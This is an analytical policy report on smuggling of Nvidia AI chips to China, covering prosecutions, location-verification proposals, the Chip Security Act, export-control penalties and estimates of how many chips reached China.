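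The sums in the table cannot be added up to get the value of what reached China. Most of the charges are for conspiracy, an agreement to commit a crime, which prosecutors can charge even if no chip leaves the country. The $160 million in Operation Gatekeeper includes both completed and attempted exports, and nothing from the $170 million order reached China.

Police raided 22 locations in the Singapore case. The House Select Committee on China says the scheme used a shell company called Luxuriate Your Life as a false end user. Prosecutors in the ALX case say the defendants made at least 21 shipments.

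The four defendants in the Janford case allegedly worked together from September 2023 to November 2025. Two of them owned Janford, and another supplied chips through his electronics company in Alabama. Prosecutors say the group received more than $3.89 million from China. It exported 400 A100s, an Nvidia chip from the generation before the H100, in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

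In Operation Gatekeeper, a larger case, Alperovitch says that a Texas businessman and his company received more than $50 million from China to pay for the scheme. The Justice Department announced the operation in December 2025, the same month that President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China. Exporters could therefore soon seek licenses to sell China the same type of chips as some of the hardware in the case. Chinese buyers might have less reason to pay smugglers for H200s if Beijing let the licensed ones in, but it has admitted few so far.

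### How the $170 million order failed

The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* describes how two companies' checks stopped an order. Prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong and two Americans, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. The three allegedly began working together in May 2023.

That October, English ordered 750 servers from a California company in the name of a Thai business. Six hundred of them contained a chip that needed a license for export to China. He signed a certificate saying that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million toward the order.

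English then asked the server company to add Zheng and Kelly to an email discussion about its compliance review. An employee replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was included. In February, the chipmaker tried to verify the Thai end user but could not. The sale did not go through. English tried again in April with a second Thai company and an order for 500 servers. That attempt also failed.

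Text messages are an important part of the evidence. When Kelly drafted a message looking for new partners, Zheng allegedly told him not to mention China because doing so would attract the US government's attention. In March 2026, agents arrested Zheng and the two Americans surrendered. The case was still at the charging stage then.

The California company was probably Super Micro. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* matched a model number on a purchase order in the court papers to a Super Micro server. Prosecutors have not accused the company of wrongdoing in this case.

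If CRN is right, the same company's compliance checks stopped one false buyer but not another, which allegedly bought $2.5 billion of servers. The first attempt involved outsiders who made careless mistakes and were asked ordinary questions. A senior executive and a manager allegedly helped the second buyer answer such questions. Better customer checks would help against people like English, but a manufacturer also needs compliance staff whom its sales executives cannot overrule.

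### DeepSeek's reported Blackwell chips

The criminal cases mostly concern middlemen, and the House Select Committee on China does not name the companies that were to use the chips in its summaries of the cases. For an example of a user, it relied on news reports about DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. The committee had said in an earlier investigation that DeepSeek trained models on restricted Nvidia chips.

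In December 2025, the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on "several thousand" Blackwell chips. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of the kind of smuggling the report described and thought it far-fetched, but would pursue any tip.

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek was using the chips. The official said they were "likely clustered" at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, and that the company would probably remove technical signs that could reveal which chips it had used. Bloomberg reported in April that DeepSeek was hiring engineers for the data center. The committee printed no reply from DeepSeek or the Chinese government.

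The official's statement makes the claim more credible, because the US government may have intelligence that reporters do not. But the official was unnamed, described the location only as likely, and gave no public evidence of how the chips entered China. The job advertisements support the report that DeepSeek has a data center in Inner Mongolia but do not show what is inside it.

The reported quantity is plausible. Several thousand Blackwell chips would fill a few hundred eight-chip servers, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted at least that much hardware in a few weeks. Their indictment includes B200s, but the Justice Department's March announcement does not connect the servers to DeepSeek.

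The evidence about DeepSeek is weaker than the loan filings from Shanghai, which identify a particular Blackwell rack.

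## Detecting diverted chips and punishing sellers

In the Super Micro case, Commerce Department inspectors looked for the buyer's servers about seven months after the last of the shipments that prosecutors describe in most detail. In its April report, the House Select Committee on China called enforcement "largely reactive" because investigators often start after the chips have changed hands and must trace them through shell companies and shipping records. The committee wanted Congress to require a way of detecting diversion in exported chips and to increase the penalties for sellers. By early December 2026, lawmakers were negotiating over the detection requirement as part of the annual defense bill.

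### Who checks a shipment

The exporter makes the first check, and often the only one before delivery. It finds out who the buyer is, checks the names against the Entity List and other government lists, and declares the goods and their destination. If the sale needs a license, BIS and other agencies review the application. Customs officers can open only a small share of the shipments leaving the country.

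Before the November 2026 rule, BIS had no application to review for most sales to Southeast Asia, so sellers had to vet buyers on their own. After the sale, neither exporters nor Commerce officials could reliably tell where the chips were, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a 2024 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can inspect a buyer abroad through an end-use check, which its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) calls a critical element of the bureau's efforts. An official may visit before BIS grants a license to see whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible use for the goods. After delivery, an official may ask to see the goods and compare their serial numbers with the shipping records. Both kinds of visit depend on the host government's cooperation.

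In China that cooperation is slow. According to a bipartisan House letter about chipmaking machines, which the committee quotes, visits can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort the inspectors. Inspectors would probably face the same conditions when checking on licensed H200s, which are much easier to move before a visit. One of the larger chipmaking machines ships in dozens of freight containers, while a server with eight H200s fits on a pallet.

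BIS had a budget of $235 million in fiscal year 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. This budget had to cover licensing and enforcement for all dual-use goods. The same amount would have bought about 73 of the Blackwell racks that Megaspeed's subsidiary ordered at $3.2 million each. GAO, the congressional watchdog, counted 585 funded positions at BIS in 2024, up from 403 in 2013. BIS used its largest recent increases mainly to enforce controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and to set up an office for information technology security.

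For fiscal 2027 BIS asked Congress for $450 million and 1,077 positions. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* lists what the money would pay for:

- 290 more export enforcement agents in the United States;
- 57 more people to generate leads and prosecute cases;
- 38 engineers to decide which products need a license and to testify in criminal cases; and
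- 40 more export control officers posted abroad, who monitor how buyers use American goods.

Mondaq describes all 1,077 positions as new, but they are almost certainly the total, since these four groups add up to only 425.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Fines are a poor measure of success, because an agency that deterred smuggling would collect few. Measuring success by fines could also lead agents to focus on large American companies, which can pay, rather than brokers abroad, who often can't or won't.

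### How location verification works

Location verification means estimating where a chip is operating after its sale. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes three methods: a GPS receiver in the chip, "pings" between the chip and a tracking site, and geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside set boundaries. GPS works poorly in data centers because satellite signals are weak indoors and smugglers can fake them. Geofencing is the most like a remote off switch. Pings don't require a satellite signal or the ability to disable the chip.

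A ping system could work like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret cryptographic key in each chip and records which key belongs to which serial number.
2. A trusted organization runs servers, called landmarks, at known places around the world.
3. A landmark sends the chip a random number over the internet.
4. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time.
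5. The landmark measures how long the exchange took. It multiplies half that time by the fastest speed at which the signal could have traveled, which gives the greatest possible distance to the chip.
6. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere within all of their limits.

Suppose a chip is supposed to be in a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in nearby Singapore sends it a signal and receives a reply 4 milliseconds later. The signal spent at most 2 milliseconds traveling each way. Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip is at most 400 kilometers from Singapore. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, the limit would be 600 kilometers. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometers away, and a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds through fiber,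 so the chip is not in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the limit would be 15 × 200, or 3,000 kilometers, which includes Johor, Hainan and Hong Kong. Congested networks and indirect cable routes also slow replies from chips that have not been diverted, so a slow reply does not prove that a chip is in China, though a fast one can rule that out.

Alperovitch told the committee that chip designers could easily adopt the method he had proposed, which requires no GPS receiver or communications hardware inside the chip. This is plausible for a method based on pings, since the server around the chip already has a network connection and the landmark does the timing. He also said the technology in the Chip Security Act is "not a kill switch" and does not enforce anything on its own. It would give exporters, and potentially BIS, more information about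 where chips are running, but investigators would still have to act on it.

Pings have several technical limits:

- Some operators keep their servers off the public internet. A chip that never replies may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or on an isolated network.
- A smuggler cannot make a signal travel faster than light, but one who extracted the key from a chip could answer from a different machine in Malaysia.
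- Any time the chip takes to prepare its reply widens the estimate. One extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the limit.
- The method works badly near borders. A 2-millisecond reply gives a limit of 200 kilometers, which would not separate a data center in northern Vietnam from one across the border in China.

Verifying a chip's location also doesn't identify its user. The B200s that ByteDance planned to rent in Malaysia would have passed every location test, because they were where the owner said they were.

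Pings could, however, have been very effective against the method allegedly used in the Super Micro case, because a non-working dummy with a real serial-number sticker cannot sign a random number. If the chips had had such a system, thousands of them would have stopped replying from their declared location, or started replying too slowly, within weeks of delivery.

Some supporters say verification would also help exporters. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that it would let the United States ship more chips to "semi-trusted" countries, because the United States could check that buyers there were not passing them on.

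### Nvidia's objections and its own software

Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches and back doors in its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them and customers would lose trust in American products. This argument is strong against a remote off switch but weaker against a ping, although any software that can use a chip's secret key gives attackers a new target.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, raised a different objection in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could of course track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes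 a report by MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Both statements could be true, since a measure that Nvidia can build may still be untested at scale or too difficult for a smaller chip company, but Foster's account makes it hard to believe that Nvidia lacks the means.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor how their chips perform across data centers and can indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A year later, Huang told senators that the company had developed and deployed it "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling".

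A tool that customers choose to install will mostly report on customers with nothing to hide. Nvidia seems to have accepted this. Dille (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, reported the company's plans on November 30, just before Huang's appearances in Congress. Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) says Nvidia will make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers. How much mandatory tracking helps will depend on which customers it covers and what Nvidia does when a chip stops reporting. A contract with the first buyer also does little to bind a second buyer that Nvidia does not know about.

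### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act (S. 1705) in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version (H.R. 3447). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that location verification gained support that July, when the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore it.

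People often describe the bill as a tracking mandate, but the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 leaves the method to the Commerce Department. The department could require pings. It could also accept periodic audits at the buyer's site or statements from companies about where their chips are. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that quotes the March text at length, sets out its deadlines:

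| Requirement | Deadline in the March 2026 text | In the May 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce must require covered chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that can reliably show illegal diversion, as far as practicable | One year after the bill becomes law | 180 days |
| Commerce must issue a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering | One year | 180 days |
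| Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms | Two years | One year |
| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | Up to two years after the assessment | Commerce had to require them |

The reporting rule may be the most useful of these. Companies would have to report any chip whose location they could not confirm after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. A smuggler could not avoid attention simply by disconnecting the chip, and BIS would learn about the problem without first having to suspect the buyer.

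Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the bill passes, and that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. A buyer could therefore prepare for them, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did.

The bill also leaves a gap inside the United States, because it covers only chips that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. A smuggler who buys chips from an American dealer and hides the export will not add a security mechanism to them. If manufacturers built pings into every chip they made, the smuggled chips would have them too, but audits of approved foreign buyers would miss these chips.

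The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, according to its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to the bill tracker WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. By November it was one of three chip bills that senators were considering for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) suggested late that month that tighter controls might get enough votes to override a veto. On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

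The Chip Security Act was still not law in early December, and negotiators could change the March text. Even if it passes, exporters will probably provide much of the first information about a missing chip. McGuire thinks the hearings on Nvidia and Megaspeed showed the risk of leaving export control enforcement to private companies, and wants investigators to establish directly how many chips went to which data centers.

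### What civil and criminal cases can impose

Once investigators find a diversion, the government can bring a criminal case, a civil one or both. The maximum penalties come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

| | Civil case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| What the government must prove | That an unlicensed export took place, even if the seller did not know | That the defendant broke the rules willfully |
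| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Maximum fine | About $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation, or up to twice the gain under a general federal law on fines |
| Other penalties | Loss of export privileges | Up to 20 years in prison, and loss of the proceeds |

Criminal cases are slow. Prosecutors announced charges over the failed $170 million order through Thailand more than two years after the server company became suspicious. Wally Liaw's trial is due to begin almost two years after the shipments in April and May 2025.

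The House Select Committee on China argued that the penalties do not deter violations. It wrote that smugglers know a criminal violation is very hard to prove, and that exporters do too little checking because they know civil fines have "tight statutory caps". *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026), a summary of a briefing by the advocacy group FDD Action on the day of the hearing, similarly describes civil penalties as often no more than a cost of doing business.

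The caps seem to be only part of the problem. For example, suppose a manufacturer sells 400 H200 servers to a front company for $250,000 each, or $100 million in total, and earns a 10% profit. A broker then sells them in China for 50% more than the front company paid.

- The manufacturer makes $10 million. The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the sale, or $200 million, which is 20 times its profit.
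- The broker makes $50 million. A criminal fine of $1 million would take 2% of that, but a court could go as high as $100 million under the general law, take the proceeds and send the broker to prison.

If the manufacturer expected the maximum fine, the sale would lose money on average if the chance of being caught was above 5%. If it expected to settle for a quarter of the maximum, or $50 million, that threshold would rise to 20%. So the maximum fine matters less than how often BIS finds violations and how much of the maximum it demands. For the broker, deterrence depends mainly on whether the government can arrest the person or seize the money. Two of the three remaining defendants in the Super Micro case are fugitives.

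The cap on penalties is much tighter when the transaction is small compared with the harm. A contractor may earn little from repairing a restricted chipmaking machine, yet the repair may help a Chinese factory make chips worth billions of dollars. The committee was also thinking of such cases when it asked for higher penalties.

Its own corporate example shows that existing law can already produce large payments. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip design software, agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy and to pay more than $140 million to resolve criminal and civil charges. It had unlawfully exported design tools, through front entities, to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List. The payment was substantial but manageable, at about 3% of the $4.6 billion in revenue Cadence reported for 2024.

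Penalties also seem to be rising without a new law. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that penalties before the Trump administration had been "anemic" (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) found in September that penalties were going up and that pending bills could raise fines further.

### Proposals for stronger penalties

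Alperovitch wanted the government to bring civil cases more often, because they need less evidence than prosecutions, and to keep criminal cases for serious violations. A company that prosecutors could not convict might still pay a large fine, lose its export privileges, government contracts and place on approved vendor lists, and be publicly named as a violator. For a company that sells mostly abroad, losing the right to export would be far worse than almost any fine. But BIS would hesitate to impose that punishment on a supplier as important as Nvidia, so fines and public naming are the more realistic threats for the largest companies.

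This proposal depends on the BIS budget because more civil cases would require more investigators. FDD Action's experts think the time limits on cases are too short for unwinding complicated smuggling networks and that insiders have too little reason to report violations. They recommended bills to extend the limits, raise penalties and encourage whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could speed up detection because an employee at a front company may know about a violation long before an auditor discovers it.

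The House Select Committee on China also wanted chief executives to take personal responsibility. Before BIS granted a license for a military end user or another high-risk export, the applicant's chief executive would have to certify that the application was complete and accurate, that the company had made reasonable checks, and that its internal controls were reasonably designed to prevent diversion. A chief executive who knowingly or recklessly gave a false certification could face civil and criminal liability.

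Recklessness is easier to prove than willfulness, so an executive could not safely ignore warnings from compliance staff. But the certification would apply only to license applications. It would have covered few sales to Southeast Asia before the November 2026 rule, though it would cover many more now.

Companies object to the cost of these measures and to the risk of being punished for someone else's lies. A determined smuggler can fake leases, certificates and even servers.

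Powers (2026) adds in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is engaging less with industry while emphasizing enforcement more. This is a problem for smaller exporters, which cannot hire an intelligence department as Nvidia has done, but it is a weaker excuse for companies that sell thousands of servers.

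## How many chips come through each channel

Huawei's chips were probably China's largest source of new AI computing power in 2026. Smugglers had supplied perhaps a third of the computing power in China at the end of 2025, while the H200s that the US licensed have added little so far. Nobody has a full count for any of these sources, and the smuggling estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

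### Where Moolenaar's range came from

In his opening statement, Moolenaar said estimates of China's illegally obtained chips ran from "tens of thousands of chips to several hundred thousand chips". He gave no source and did not say what period they covered. His range is close to the one in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. If Moolenaar was using that estimate, the total by the time he spoke would have been considerably higher.

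The CNAS researchers started from six news outlets' reports of smuggling. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers said how much stock they had, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. The researchers called these data patchy and likely unreliable. Several sellers could have been advertising the same stock.

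They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, such as the number of front companies or the size of their orders, and works out the total. After many repetitions, the spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is. The researchers simulated two routes:

- Shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers and ship them on to China.
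- Smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, order large numbers directly from server makers or chip companies, and send some of them to China.

The second route closely resembles what investigators later suspected Megaspeed of doing. The 90% range for 2024 was about 20,000 to 800,000 chips.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, published a larger study, *Diversion and resale* (2026), 13 days after the hearing. It estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

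An H100-equivalent expresses any chip's speed as a number of Nvidia H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this number is the chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same speed, so it counts as one. A B200 counts as about 2.3 and an older A100 as about 0.3.

Epoch made two estimates and combined them. The first concerns diversion, meaning how many chips left legitimate supply chains. A simplified version of the calculation goes like this:

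1. Epoch listed the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025. They came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which the Super Micro case accounted for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000.
2. It allowed for the possibility that only half of the Super Micro servers, and none of Megaspeed's missing chips, had gone to China. Taking the middle of each range leaves about 190,000.
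3. It assumed that about 80% of what had been alleged was accurate, which leaves about 150,000.
4. It assumed that about a quarter of all smuggling had come to light. Dividing 150,000 by 0.25 gives 600,000.

Epoch's full simulation produced a median of 530,000 for this method. Most of the uncertainty comes from the fourth step, a guess at the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch based this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same arithmetic would give about 190,000 if the share were 80% and 1.5 million if it were only 10%, which are close to the ends of Epoch's own range for diversion, 180,000 to 1.6 million.

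The second estimate covers resale inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then raised the total to include chips that didn't pass through dealers reporters could find. The median estimate was 700,000.

The two methods give fairly similar results, but they are not independent. Both use some of the same press reports, and the resale method draws on the CNAS model. Epoch also cites an estimate by ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but that estimate started from the CNAS figure too.

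The two largest entries in Epoch's list are also open to question. Epoch converted the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers into about 80,000 chips, or $31,000 each. That is roughly what Megaspeed's subsidiary recorded paying per H200, yet Epoch assumed half the chips were the more expensive B200s. At the server prices applied earlier to the indictment's $510 million, $2.5 billion would buy about 82,000 H100-equivalents, not 141,000.

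Epoch's figure for Megaspeed relied on a Bloomberg report that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may have gone to China, but some could have been in storage or awaiting installation. Epoch also treated Megaspeed and the buyer in the Super Micro case as separate. Prosecutors now say that a defendant in that case ordered servers for Megaspeed, so Epoch may have counted some hardware in both entries.

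### Evidence since April

Nobody appears to have published a new estimate of total smuggling since the reports about Megaspeed in November 2026. Jensen Huang's testimony in December did not include a count, as McGuire complained.

Trade records offer a partial check because they do not depend on informants or prosecutors. A September analysis, summarized in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, compared what China and Malaysia recorded about their trade in 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion. At about $30,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for roughly 100,000 of them, or perhaps half to two-thirds as many if the Chinese values included smugglers' markups. The gap is consistent with smuggling on the scale Epoch estimated, since Malaysia is only one route. But it is not proof,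 because countries often record the same shipment differently and not every server contains a restricted chip.

Counts based on records that name particular chips are far smaller. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the same price per chip, those shipments would amount to fewer than 500 H100-equivalents, or less than 0.1% of Epoch's median. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it could count only chips named in a document.

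Seizures are an even worse measure. A seized chip is one that did not reach China, and the number seized depends on how many agents are looking, so adding agents might raise seizures while smuggling fell. Investigators also tend to act late. In the Janford case, two shipments had already gone before they stopped the next two. Epoch therefore distinguishes detecting a shipment from intercepting it. It assumed a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments.

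### The channels side by side

The figures below cover different periods, and some overlap, so they do not add up to a total.

| Channel | Chips | H100-equivalents | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s that Washington would allow, 2026 | Up to 1 million | Up to 1 million | Reported ceiling |
| Licensed H200s in mainland China, 2026 | Tens of thousands | Tens of thousands | Reported deliveries |
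| RTX Pro 5500 cards, 2026 | More than 3 million | About 900,000 at most | Reported orders |
| ByteDance's rented B200s in Malaysia | 36,000 | 82,000 | Reported size of project |
| Megaspeed chips that Nvidia found at its sites | 86,000 | 86,000 to 196,000 | Reported count, users uncertain |
| Super Micro servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China, April to May 2025 | 7,300 to 17,000 | About 17,000 | Allegation, converted from $510 million |
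| All smuggling through 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Model estimate |
| Huawei's production, 2025 | 800,000 | About 640,000 at most | Model estimate |
| Huawei's production, 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 | Model estimate |

James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each Chinese company's allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 H200s. Washington approved ten companies, which puts the ceiling at 1 million chips. That is slightly more than the cap of nearly 900,000 that Khawam calculated, so the companies probably could not all have used their full allowance. The delivered chips count toward this allowance.

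The table's figure for the RTX Pro 5500 is an upper limit. Chips that need no license must score below 4,800, about 0.3 of an H100's 15,800. Many must stay under lower limits, so the real total is probably well below 900,000.

ByteDance's project has 36,000 B200s. Each B200 scores 36,000, compared with 15,800 for an H100, so the project comes to about 82,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's figures imply a slightly higher value for the B200, which would give 90,000. The low end of the Megaspeed range assumes that all its chips are H200s, and the high end assumes that they are all B200s. Megaspeed's 86,000 chips do not overlap with the missing 50,000 in Epoch's smuggling list, provided they stayed where Nvidia found them.

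The smuggling estimate already includes the Super Micro servers. They come to about 17,000 H100-equivalents whether the $510 million bought H200s or B200s, because a B200 costs roughly 2.3 times as much as an H200 and is 2.3 times as fast.

### Which channel is largest

The split between lawful purchases and smuggling changes from year to year, but the two were probably of similar size in 2024. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought in about 159,000 H100-equivalents that year. Chinese companies lawfully imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s between the H20's introduction in 2024 and the new license requirement in April 2025.

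In 2025, smuggling grew to an estimated 480,000 chips (range 189,000 to 1.3 million), partly because of the H20 restriction. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July, while Chinese companies could not get H20s.

Huawei may have provided more than smuggling did in 2025, but estimates differ. Epoch AI believes Huawei produced 800,000 AI chips that year, while the House Select Committee on China cited US officials who thought it could make no more than about 200,000. Huawei's best chip that year was equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100, so Epoch's estimate comes to at most 640,000 H100-equivalents and the officials' to at most 160,000. If the lower estimate is right, smuggling was clearly the larger source.

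Epoch's estimate for Huawei in 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice Khawam's figure for all of China's factories. No comparable estimate exists for smuggling in 2026. Epoch thought the prosecutions might have reduced smuggling, and legal H200s could also have weakened demand for smuggled chips if Beijing had let more of them in.

China's domestic production also depends partly on foreign memory. Epoch estimates that about 430,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips used high-bandwidth memory that was stockpiled from abroad or smuggled, and that another 80,000 used newly smuggled memory. Together these chips account for more than 40% of Huawei's computing power for the year. Smuggled memory may therefore add to China's chip supply even when no finished American chip crosses the border.

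The H200 could quickly change the ranking of the channels. If Beijing let in the 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong, they would add almost as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. Nvidia's sales to China have already been hard to predict. In late August the company still forecast no data-center revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*), but it reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales there for the quarter that ended in October.

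Rented chips are the hardest to rank, because Epoch's smuggling study excludes them and the table includes only two suppliers. Even if Chinese customers used every Megaspeed chip that Nvidia found, those two suppliers would provide at most about 280,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips. Rentals from other suppliers could make up the difference.

Counting in H100-equivalents probably makes Huawei's chips look better than they are, because it leaves out memory, software and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. CNAS looked at 22 notable models developed in China by 2025 whose hardware was public, and found that only two had been trained on Chinese chips. Smuggled and rented American chips may therefore matter more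 for training than the totals suggest.

### Huawei's 750,000 chips and a week of American production

Moolenaar told the committee that Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its 950PR chips, and that this was equal to less than one week of American AI chip production after adjusting for quality. He did not show the calculation, but Epoch AI has since published enough data to check it.

The 950PR is about half as fast as an H100, so 750,000 of them provide about 375,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, or about 442,000 a week, so Huawei's 750,000 chips equal about six days of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists third-quarter shipments of 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own design, or about 154,000 a week. Huawei's chips equal about four and a half days of Nvidia's and Google's combined output.

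The claim was closer to being wrong in April, because Nvidia's output was lower then. Epoch finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If Nvidia grew at that rate, it shipped roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents a week in the first quarter, and Huawei's 750,000 chips would have equaled nearly nine days of Nvidia's output. But Huawei's number was a plan for the whole year, so it is fairer to compare it with Nvidia's average for the year, and by that comparison Moolenaar was right.

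His comparison leaves out half of Huawei's production. All 1.5 million chips that Epoch expects from Huawei in 2026 would equal about two weeks of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches nearly the same result by assuming that Huawei makes 2 million chips, which would give it about 4% of Nvidia's computing power. "American production" also includes many chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan for American companies.

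### China's computing power compared with Google's

Mahmood testified that all Chinese entities together owned "five times less" AI computing power than Google. His source, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), supports this claim. At the end of 2025, Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total, and Chinese companies had just over 5%.

Epoch counted only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips in its Chinese total and left out smuggled chips, although their buyers own them. Chinese companies together owned roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in lawful and domestic chips. Adding Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents raises that to about 1.8 million, or 35% of Google's total. The share would be 28% with the low smuggling estimate and 54% with the high one.

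The totals also count chips by owner rather than by user, so Epoch's Chinese total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, while Google's includes chips that it rents to other companies, such as the American AI developer Anthropic.

The gap has probably widened since then. Shipments of Google-designed chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 and totaled about 3 million H100-equivalents over the two quarters. That is more than three times what Epoch expects Huawei to produce all year, though some of the Google-designed chips may have gone to Google's customers.

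## Why the witnesses called Chinese access a security threat

Chinese companies probably owned about a third as much AI computing power as Google at the end of 2025, even counting smuggled chips, yet their best models were only months behind American ones. Alperovitch thought more American chips would help China close the gap, with military consequences that might be permanent. Mahmood worried more about Chinese companies stealing American models or copying them through distillation. Evidence since April supports parts of both arguments, but computing power is not China's only constraint, and nobody has shown that distillation accounts for most of its progress.

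Alperovitch's argument has three steps:

1. Compute limits a country's progress in AI more than talent, data or money does.
2. Better AI gives a country more military power.
3. At some point AI systems will start to speed up their own improvement, and the first country to get there may gain a lead that others can never close.

He also made a legal argument, that selling advanced chips to any Chinese company risks supplying the Chinese military.

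### Whether compute holds China back

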